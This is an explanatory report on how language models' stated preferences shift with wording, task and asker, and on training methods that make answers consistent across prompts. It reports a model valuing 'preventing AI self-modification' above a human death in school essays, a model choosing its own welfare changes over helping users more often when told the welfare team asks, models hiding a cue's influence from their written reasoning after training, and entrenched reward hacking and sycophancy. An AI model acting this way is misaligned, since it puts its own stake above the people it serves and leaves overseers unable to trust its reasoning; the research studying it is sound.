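To explain the inconsistencies, Chawla and colleagues propose that a model holds several rankings, each consistent in itself, and uses one of them for each answer. They use the word "holds" in a limited sense, meaning only that the model's choices look as if it did. In their model, the system draws ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then flips a fair coin with probability $\alpha_k$, to allow for cases in which a language model picks at random, and otherwise follows the ranking:

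$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in ranking $k$. The model allows at most five rankings, and the fit can put nearly all the weight on fewer. The effective number of rankings is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
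|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly. Values near 5 are also doubtful because they are at the model's limit and because, in tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but not five.

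The researchers tested the mixture by leaving out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting the answers to those pairs. In most cases it predicted as well as or better than a single ranking. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and there was little or no gain on the jokes and the cities.

Human answers to the moral dilemmas split into three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors people of high status such as doctors and executives, and a minor one has the remaining 15%. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, close to the largest human one. Gemma 3 12B had two main rankings, which matched neither of the two larger human ones.

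On factual questions, the additional rankings are mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking put Denver 41st of 50 cities, but two others, with a combined weight of 41%, put it near the top, almost level with New York. Several rankings in a model's answers can therefore be a sign of several value systems only when the question is about values.

The mixture doesn't account for all the inconsistency either. OLMo 3 had one of the largest excess shortfalls on the half-life task, nearly 8 points, yet the fit found only one ranking there. The fit also found only one ranking for Gemma 3 on that task, despite an excess shortfall of about 4 points. Something else must have caused the violations in these cases, possibly uneven noise, a bias toward certain letters, or errors about particular pairs.

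### Films, and a wording that asks something else

Jee and Shaw found fewer inconsistencies than a single ranking with noise would predict, which seems to contradict the previous result. Among sets of three films, 4% to 13% formed a cycle, depending on the model. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of sets, and a simulation based on the fitted ranking produced them in 16% to 20%.

The difference probably comes from the temperature. The film survey used temperature zero, at which a model that slightly prefers one film picks it nearly every time. The simulation drew each answer at random from the fitted probabilities, which added noise that the real answers mostly lacked. A low number of cycles at temperature zero shows that the models were steady, but is weak evidence that one ranking explains their choices. The film survey also included large commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and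 Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the mixture study used open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters.

The film survey is more informative about wording. Four of the larger models ranked 200 films under four questions, with 4,000 comparisons for each question. Three of the questions asked which film the model preferred, which it liked more and which was closer to its taste. The rankings from these three correlated at about 0.85. Rankings from repeated runs of the same question correlated at 0.83 to 0.93 on average, so rewording the question changed the ranking hardly more than asking it again.

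The remaining question asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience. Its ranking correlated with the other three at only 0.26 to 0.31.

Jee and Shaw expected this and included the question as a contrast. Someone can love a slow, difficult film and recommend an adventure film to a stranger without inconsistency. The result is still awkward for a survey that tries to balance wordings, because a designer who wants varied questions about films could easily add "Which would you recommend?" to the list. If all four questions had equal weight, the pooled ranking would mostly follow the three about taste. With one question of each kind, it would be a compromise between two rather different rankings. The designer has to decide whether the system should report the model's taste or its advice.

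A user's own wording may also leave this open. A request for "a good film for tonight" could mean either, and the choice of prompts would then decide which.

### Telling the results apart

A balanced survey can leave a stable ranking, indifference, or several rankings mixed together, and a pooled share doesn't always show which.

A stable ranking is the easiest to recognize. The model's usual choice is the same in every order and every equivalent wording, and its choices across different pairs are consistent with a single ranking. The answers to the three questions about taste in films come close to this, although the survey did not check each pair in both orders. Fragile preferences can also be part of a stable ranking, but detecting them takes hundreds of answers at a temperature above zero.

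A model that mixes opposing rankings can give the same pairwise results as one with no preference. Suppose half of a model's answers follow the ranking train, car, bus and the other half follow the reverse. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if the model were indifferent. More pairwise questions can't distinguish the two cases, however carefully the survey balances order and wording.

Asking for a complete ranking in each reply could distinguish an indifferent model from one with two opposite rankings. Three options have six possible orders. A model with two opposite rankings would return only two of them, while an indifferent model would return all six about equally often if the survey also shuffles the list it shows. Slightly changing one option would also help. If a model is indifferent between a car and $3,000, offering $3,300 should shift the pooled answers towards the money.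 If half its answers strongly favor the car and half strongly favor the cash, an extra $300 should change almost nothing. The jump from $3,000 to $10,000 in the experiment with GPT-4o was too large to distinguish these two cases.

When a system must choose between tied options and the model is indifferent, any tie-breaking rule will do, including a coin flip. If the tie comes from two opposed rankings, the rule matters more because it decides which of two coherent views the system follows, and a small change in the prompt weights could switch it to the other.

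## Preference surveys that change the surrounding task

In the surveys described so far, the model only had to make a choice. Trhlik and colleagues reran smaller versions of two published surveys inside larger tasks to test whether rankings that hold under rewording and reordering also hold when the task changes.

### Placing a question inside a task

Trhlik and colleagues used five task contexts. Four were writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. The fifth was the bare question, as in the earlier surveys. They named the task in a line above the question and, in a line below the options, told the model to reason within it. The model could then write up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. The overall patterns were the same when they allowed only a single token, as the original surveys did.

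Both surveys presented every pair of options in both orders. One covered 105 pairs of countries on six traits, with 20 repeats in each order, and the other covered 1,225 pairs of outcomes, with 10 in each order. Across the five contexts, this gives 248,500 answers per model, or a little over 1.2 million for the five models.

Researchers already knew that a model expresses different values when a prompt tells it to play a different person, which is what such a prompt asks for. A writing task doesn't assign a persona, but it sets the tone, audience and point of view all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects on the answer. The video script comes close to assigning a persona, since the model has to write in the first person as the user who will deliver it.

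### Rankings of countries

Four of the six traits were matters of taste: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have answers one can look up, although people weigh the parts of democracy differently. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the choices differed between each of the ten pairs of contexts, for a total of 300 tests. The difference was significant in 37% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The share was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for the factual traits.

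| Model | Significant tests on taste (of 40) | Significant tests on facts (of 20) | Exchange rates: largest divided by smallest, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 5 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 5 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 20 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 14 | 6 | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 14 | 3.68 |

(The last column belongs to the second survey, discussed below.)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception to the general pattern, because its answers changed more often on facts than on taste. Life expectancy in Peru doesn't depend on whether the answer is for an essay or a video, so a difference in audience can't justify these changes. They may be small, though, because a significance test can detect any consistent shift, especially in a model whose answers vary little at random. The average gap in rank between countries of the Global North (mostly richer ones) and the Global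 South changed by only 0.4 places between contexts on the factual traits, compared with 1.9 places on matters of taste.

The task also changed how much the option order mattered. With the bare question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the same country in both orders in 92% of trials, but within a Reddit post, only 72%. A system that pools several tasks therefore has to balance the order separately within each one. The 300 tests excluded trials where the two orders disagreed, so order effects don't account for the 37%.

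Trhlik and colleagues then applied the same test to paraphrasing and temperature, using only Llama 3.3 70B. Paraphrasing produced 3 significant differences in 30 tests. At least that many would occur by chance nearly a fifth of the time if the tests were independent. Changing the temperature, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, produced 8 in 150, about the number expected from chance. Changing the task produced 22 in 60 for the same model. The gap is convincing for this model, but the comparison counts detectable shifts without measuring their size.

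### Values and exchange rates

The second survey reused the method of *Utility Engineering*, including its fitted scale of value, on 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems and the model's own fate. The broad order was similar across contexts. Rankings from any two contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, though, as in the original survey, a high correlation is easy to reach when the outcomes differ so much. The order of closely ranked outcomes was less stable. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and the average shift was 2.5 places out of 50. Outcomes involving animals and human lives moved most, and world events moved least.

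Some of these local changes affect how a model ranks outcomes. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked "preventing AI self-modification" above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, the ratios between the fitted values of two outcomes. If saving a life in one region scores 3 and saving a life in another scores 1.5, the first is worth two of the second. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest exchange rate found in the five contexts by the smallest. The median of these ratios averaged 2.47 across the five models, so a rate of two to one in one context could become almost five to one in another. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55.

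Both figures probably overstate the effect of the task. Sampling noise alone would separate the largest of five estimates from the smallest, and the main analysis doesn't compare 2.47 with the ratio from five runs of the same context. Exchange rates also depend on where zero is set. Choices between pairs reveal only the distances between outcomes, so Trhlik and colleagues set "no change" to zero in every context. Suppose two outcomes have values of 3 and 1. If a new task makes "no change" half a point more attractive and affects nothing else, the values become 2.5 and 0.5, and the exchange rate rises from 3 to 5. A shift in that one outcome can thus change all the rates at once. The variation in the dollar value of a life, a factor of about 1.9, is still striking because a million dollars is well away from zero for most models.

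### The bare question is a context too

The results don't support treating the bare question as the model's real opinion and the tasks as distortions of it. On the country traits, all five models leaned more towards the Global North under the bare question than they did on average across contexts, and more towards the Global South in the video script. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues used bare questions and concluded that GPT-4o-mini favors the Global North. If that model behaves like these five, the audit measured it near the Global North end of its range.

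In the survey of values, outcomes moved by an average of 2.7 places between the bare question and the other contexts. The Reddit post differed more from the rest, by 3.0 places, and the other three contexts differed less, by about 2.3. If the bare question were a neutral average of the other contexts, it would be closer to them than they are to one another.

The models' written reasoning suggests that this happens because a prompt that names no task still leaves the model to choose a tone and imagine a reader. The models answered the bare question in a formal, essay-like style and hedged more than in any other context. Those answers are the right ones to use for predicting what a user who asks the bare question will get, but they are no more authoritative than answers from the other contexts.

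### Changing who asks

Trhlik and colleagues cite earlier evidence from a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. In April 2026, Anthropic measured Claude Mythos Preview's task preferences by having it choose between pairs from a set of 3,600 tasks and converting the choices into chess-style ratings. The company then varied the prompt. One version was a casual paraphrase, another told the model that other agents would finish whatever it left, and three more asked which task was most enjoyable, engaging or helpful. Ratings from the different versions correlated at 0.73 to 0.89, except that the "helpful" ranking correlated with the ranking of preferred tasks at only 0.48. Asking which task is most helpful differs from asking which one the model prefers, just as asking which films it recommends differs from asking which it likes.

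A second test varied the asker and the framing. The model chose between a change it had suggested for its own welfare, such as having input into its training, and helping someone or avoiding a harm. When the prompt only asked which it preferred, the model chose the welfare change over saving a user a few hours 59% of the time. The share was higher when the prompt began by stating that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, or when it warned that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. These two prompts produced shares of 83% and 91%, but Anthropic gives both figures for the welfare team in different passages. The pattern in its other models suggests that 83% belongs to the team and 91% to the warning.

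When Anthropic put each choice to the same model 30 times with different wordings and option orders, its answers differed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. A vote over wordings and orders would therefore have been stable, but mentioning the welfare team changed the result by more than 20 points. Although the rates depended on who was asking, the models ranked in the same order by how often they chose welfare changes, just as the broad order held in the survey of values.

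Anthropic's system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), gives evidence about a system in wide use, because the publicly available Fable 5.1 has the same weights. Anthropic had another Claude model conduct about 25 interviews on each of 41 questions about Mythos 5.1's own situation, varying the interviewer's persona and style. For questions about something potentially negative, Mythos 5.1 rated its feelings from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, and the average was 4.41. Ratings from interviews that pushed for a positive answer differed from those that pushed for a negative answer by 0.69 on average.

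Anthropic considers this robust, and 0.69 is small on a seven-point scale. But it is larger than the spread between the averages of four recent Claude models, which ran from 4.38 to 4.66, so comparing models on this measure requires using the same interviewers. The next version probably behaves similarly, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in its welfare assessment.

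### Inconsistency, or a good answer to a different question

One reading of these shifts is that the model is inconsistent and a system should average out the inconsistency. The factual traits support this reading, and so does the school essay in which an AI's modification outweighed a death. Writing an essay doesn't change what a life is worth, so the choice seems to follow from the kind of text the model is writing.

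On the other reading, a different audience or purpose can justify a different answer, as with the newspaper column and the travel video in the earlier train example. A model that named the same country in a video script and a school essay might not be adapting its answer to what the user needs.

An argument from economics makes this second reading more exact. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing whether a model's choices obey certain axioms, using theorems under which choices obey them if and only if a single objective could explain all the choices. The test needs no answer key. Under one axiom, a person who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded a second should not buy the second on another day when the first would have cost less than their budget.

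Suppose a model plans trips with $20. When a train ride costs $2 and a bus ride $1, it chooses eight train rides and four bus rides. When the prices are reversed, it chooses four train rides and eight bus rides. Each plan uses the whole budget, and each time the other plan would have cost $16. No single objective that values extra rides can explain both choices. But if the first plan was for a video about scenic railways and the second for a guide to villages without a station, both choices are sensible, and the inconsistency comes from pooling answers to two different tasks.

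Andrews therefore suggests fixing a role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and testing coherence within that role, because it isn't clear that answers should agree across roles. Contradictory choices within a role still count against the model if they come from paraphrases of the same problem. Fixing a role doesn't guarantee coherence, and Andrews cites a 2025 finding by Wen that giving a model an expert role made its spending choices less consistent.

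This advice doesn't settle the dispute, because it leaves open what counts as a role. Trhlik and colleagues chose tasks because a task doesn't tell the model to be someone else. One can argue that the model was an assistant helping a user throughout, so the shifts are violations, or equally that a news writer and a video blogger are effectively different roles. Anthropic comes closer to the first view. In its welfare assessments, it treats each instance, or separate run, of the model as the one that might matter morally, but assumes that preferences carry over between instances.

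### Which contexts to pool

A designer who accepts the first reading would put every question into a fixed set of tasks and pool the answers, regardless of the user's task. The result depends on which tasks are in the set. Suppose a model picks the train over the bus 58% of the time when asked the bare question, 44% in a news article, 52% in a school essay, 38% in a Reddit post and 66% in a video script. The average is 51.6%, so the system recommends the train. Without the video script, the average is 48%, and it recommends the bus. As with paraphrases, nobody can list every task in which a choice might come up. The designer could weight each task by how often users request it, but then the system's preference would change whenever the mix of requests did.

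Under the second reading, the system pools answers across wordings and option orders only within a task. This produces a separate ranking for each task, so the system has to identify which task it is doing. A user could then steer the choice by naming a different task. For example, if answers given in essays favor protecting an AI from modification, a user who wants that answer can ask for an essay.

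Whether to pool answers across tasks or keep a separate ranking for each task depends on the question. Pooling makes sense when the options have the same consequences whatever the model is writing, as with lives saved or an agent's decision to spend money, because the task is a poor reason for changing the answer. Separate rankings are better when the choice is itself part of what the audience receives, such as the example that opens an article. Factual questions need neither, because the designer can ask them outside the task and check the answers.

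Many choices fall between these cases, and an experiment could help to sort them. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in its guess about what the user expects. A designer could separate them by stating the same reader and purpose in every prompt, for example a traveler who must arrive on time, and varying only the kind of text. If the recommendation still moves from the train to the bus, the genre is responsible and there is a good case for pooling. If it does not, the earlier shifts came from the model's assumptions about the reader, and stating the reader in the prompt would remove them with a single call.

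## Experiments that train models to agree across prompts

A prompt ensemble leaves the model unchanged but requires extra calls for every question. Developers can instead train the model to give equivalent prompts the same answer, so that one call is enough. They don't necessarily need an answer key, because the model's own answers can be the training targets. In that case, the result depends on which answer they choose as the target.

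### Flip-Flop Consistency

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use a vote over prompts as the target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 11 sets of classification questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each set came with 4 to 15 templates for asking the same question. The method treats each training question as follows:

1. Compute the probability of every label under every template, and note the most probable label for each template.
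2. Skip the question if no label wins more than half of the templates.
3. Otherwise, train the model to give the majority label under all the templates.
4. Among the templates that chose the majority label, pick the few that favored it most strongly over the runner-up.
5. Pull the probabilities under the remaining templates, including the dissenting ones, towards the average of those confident few. The wider the gap, the stronger the pull.

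When all the templates agree with high confidence, the method replaces steps 4 and 5 with a mild pull of each template's output probabilities towards their average. Hejabi and colleagues describe this as aligning representations, but it acts on output probabilities, not directly on internal activations.

| Average over 11 data sets | Untrained | Swarm distillation | Majority target only (steps 1–3) | Full method |
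|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two random templates | 66.9% | 66.5% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| F1 score | 47.5 | 48.9 | 55.9 | 56.5 |
| Spread of F1 across templates (standard deviation) | 10.0 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines how often the model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The full method raised agreement by 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9, and reduced the spread by 3.3. The majority target alone produced nearly all of these improvements. Swarm distillation, an older method, pulls the templates' answers towards one another regardless of what those answers are, and it didn't raise agreement.

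The gains carried over to other tasks and templates. Hejabi and colleagues trained on one data set and tested on the others. Across 80 such pairs, F1 rose in 74 and agreement in 64. On four data sets, they also trained with some of the templates and tested on five others. Agreement and F1 on the unseen templates generally rose, and more training templates usually helped.

The researchers used labeled data to decide which version of the model to keep. They didn't compare the trained model with a vote by the untrained model over the same templates, so it is unclear whether one call to the trained model does as well as the vote it was trained to imitate.

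### Chain of Guidance

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, have the model choose among its answers instead of counting how often each one appears. GPT-4 writes four paraphrases of a question, each by a fixed rule such as using synonyms or changing the sentence structure. The model answers each paraphrase and shortens the answer to a word or two. It then sees each paraphrase again, with the short answers as options, and picks the one that seems most correct.

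All the paraphrases therefore share one list of answer options. On questions that invite common misconceptions, a classifier's score for whether GPT-4's answers imply one another rose from 48 to 90 out of 100. Raj and colleagues describe the list as also containing the known answer to the original question, so the method needs an answer key, and part of the gain may come from having the right answer among the options.

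They then used GPT-4's questions and chosen answers to fine-tune two smaller Llama models. For Llama 3 8B, the same score rose from 22 to 53 when the training updated all the weights. But the same kind of fine-tuning without Chain of Guidance reached 50, so most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning itself.

Raj and colleagues also had people mark answers as right or wrong, but only for a form of fine-tuning that changes few weights. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 49.9% to 53.1%, and the share of paraphrase pairs with two right answers rose from 32.6% to 34.7%. Scores on grade-school math problems fell clearly after fine-tuning. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) adapted Chain of Guidance to a system that looks up documents before answering, and the trained system did worse than the untrained one. On one set of open-ended questions,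 the share of answers a judge model marked correct fell from 74% to 55%, and consistency across paraphrases fell from 63% to 46%.

### A neutral prompt as the target

Bias-augmented consistency training uses a model's replies to prompts the developer trusts as training targets. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions in neutral wording and kept its replies. They then added a remark to the prompts in which the user suggests a randomly chosen option, and trained the model to give the same replies as before.

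This cut the influence of such remarks by 86% on new kinds of questions, compared with 28% for a control that trained on neutral prompts alone. For eight other influences absent from training, such as wrong worked examples, the average cut was 37%, compared with 12% for the control. Position bias hardly changed. When the model judged which of two replies was better, swapping them changed its verdict 51% of the time before training and 49% after. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to ignore an added remark, but that reordering options adds no text to ignore.

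In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried matching the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its replies. Both versions were about equally effective at making the models resist users' wrong suggestions. Matching the replies didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary questions, and it slightly raised the accuracy of the two largest Gemma models.

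Training on whole replies can also hide an influence without removing it. A neutral reply never mentions the user's suggestion, so the training penalizes any mention of it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when a cue still switched the answer after this training, their two models mentioned the cue much less often than before. A person reading the reasoning would therefore be less likely to notice it.

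Their alternative matches only how often the model gives the suggested answer. Let $p$ be that rate with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate without it. An answer receives the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. If the model gives the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without, following it earns −0.21 and not following it earns 0.14. This resisted new kinds of cues at least as well as the older method, and the models mostly kept mentioning the cues.

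Training a model to answer consistently across prompts can make it ignore useful cues as well as misleading ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four consistency methods. Suggestions of the correct answer lost about as much influence as suggestions of a wrong one. The effect was usually weaker when the suggestion came after the answer options instead of before the question, where it had appeared during training. After training with rate matching, Gemma-2-2B answered D on 54% of questions that had no cue, which made it look more resistant to suggestions of other letters than it was.

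Developers have to decide before training which parts of a prompt are irrelevant, and the model may then discount similar remarks that are relevant. For example, if a traveler choosing between train and bus mentions hating delays, that is a good reason to change the recommendation.

### When the majority is wrong

Training a model toward the majority answer across prompts reproduces any error that most of the prompts share. If five wordings split four to one on every question and the training works perfectly, all five will give the majority answer, even when it is wrong.

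| | Majority right on 70% of questions | Majority right on 40% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of an average wording, before | 62% | 44% |
| Accuracy, after | 70% | 40% |
| Pairs of wordings that agree, before | 60% | 60% |
| Pairs that agree, after | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs that agree on a wrong answer, before | 18% | 36% |
| Pairs that agree on a wrong answer, after | 30% | 60% |

Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases, but accuracy improves in one and falls in the other. Agreement on wrong answers rises in both.

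All the studies of paraphrases and templates here report some measure of accuracy as well as agreement, but none reports how often prompts agree on a wrong answer. A rough lower bound is agreement minus accuracy, because two prompts can't both be right more often than the average prompt is. On the hardest inference questions in the study by Hejabi and colleagues, agreement rose from 53% to 69% while F1 rose only from 31 to 36. If accuracy was close to F1, at least about a third of template pairs agreed on a wrong answer after training. On three other data sets where the untrained model did badly, agreement rose by one to four points while F1 stayed flat or fell. On one of them, a test of word meanings, the trained model had 87% agreement and an F1 of 10, probably because it gave nearly every question the same label.

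*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* trains a model by rewarding answers that share words with its answers to other paraphrases of the question. On two sets of open-ended questions, this raised consistency by 10 and 6 points without using correct answers in training. Judged accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on one set and fell from 61% to 59% on the other. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) used correct labels in training. The model's answers to yes-or-no questions about X-rays changed significantly less often with the wording, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions out of 158.

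Agreement may be an especially poor sign of accuracy in small models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that consistency correlated negatively with accuracy among smaller models (−0.51) and positively among larger ones (0.79).

Training a model to match its majority answer across repeated samples of one prompt can lower accuracy when the majority is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested a standard method of this kind. Accuracy rose in 23 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. The largest fall was on a set of hard mathematics questions, where Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 39.5% to 10.9%.

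A vote at run time can't cause such a fall because it doesn't change the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rewarding a wrong majority answer during training makes it more common in the next round of samples, which enlarges the majority. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) withholds the reward when the answers are widely spread, much as Flip-Flop Consistency skips questions without a majority. Neither rule prevents training on a wrong answer that appears across most prompts or samples.

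Consistency training can also strengthen a model's faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave open models faults and then applied seven consistency methods. Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored became less common in 63% of runs, but agreeing with users' wrong claims became less common in only 25%. This is probably because the loophole tricks varied from case to case, while the agreement followed a fixed pattern that survived every change of prompt. Models that already had ordinary instruction training were largely protected, with an average change near zero.

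### Preferences and option order

When a model is trained on majority answers about preferences, the targets can't pass on factual errors, but they still depend on which templates were chosen. In the earlier example, a majority vote over three prompts produced a cyclic ranking of the train, the bus and the car. Training on these majorities would teach the model the same cycle under every template.

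Flip-Flop Consistency would not correct a pure position effect. If half the templates list the train first and the model always picks the first option, the vote is tied and the method skips the question. Rate matching could handle this case, because Imran and colleagues note that the target can be the average rate over all the prompts. The model in the first train and bus example would then move towards picking the train 55% of the time, its average, in both orders. Imran and colleagues tested only the version with a neutral prompt as the target.

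### Paying once or at every call

An ensemble of five prompts needs four extra calls for every question. Imran and colleagues trained on 64 questions, sampling 128 answers per question for each of two prompts, or 16,384 answers in total. A five-prompt ensemble would use that many extra calls after 4,096 questions. Their bias-augmented training runs needed about 4,100 generated answers, which the ensemble would match after about 1,000 questions. Updating the weights takes more compute in both methods, but a busy service would still make up for it quickly.

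Developers do have to repeat this training for each new model. Irpan and colleagues found that targets from an older, weaker model gave worse results than fresh ones, so developers should generate new targets each time. They also have to check that the training hasn't damaged the model's other skills. An ensemble works even with models that users can't train, and changing its prompts requires no retraining.

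### Voting after training

Once a model gives the same answer under every prompt, combining its answers can correct little. When Li and colleagues trained their robot policy on paraphrases, the policy's disagreement across instructions fell from 0.281 to 0.204. A vote that included the original instruction lowered success before that training and made no measurable difference afterwards.

Training also makes disagreement less useful as a sign of error. In the example with five wordings, every question had a dissenting answer before training, so a system could have sent close votes to a person or a stronger model. After training, the votes are unanimous even where the answer is wrong. Hejabi and colleagues didn't test whether their trained model's confidence still matched its accuracy. A developer could keep the untrained model and run the ensemble with it on a sample of questions to see where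 the wording used to matter.
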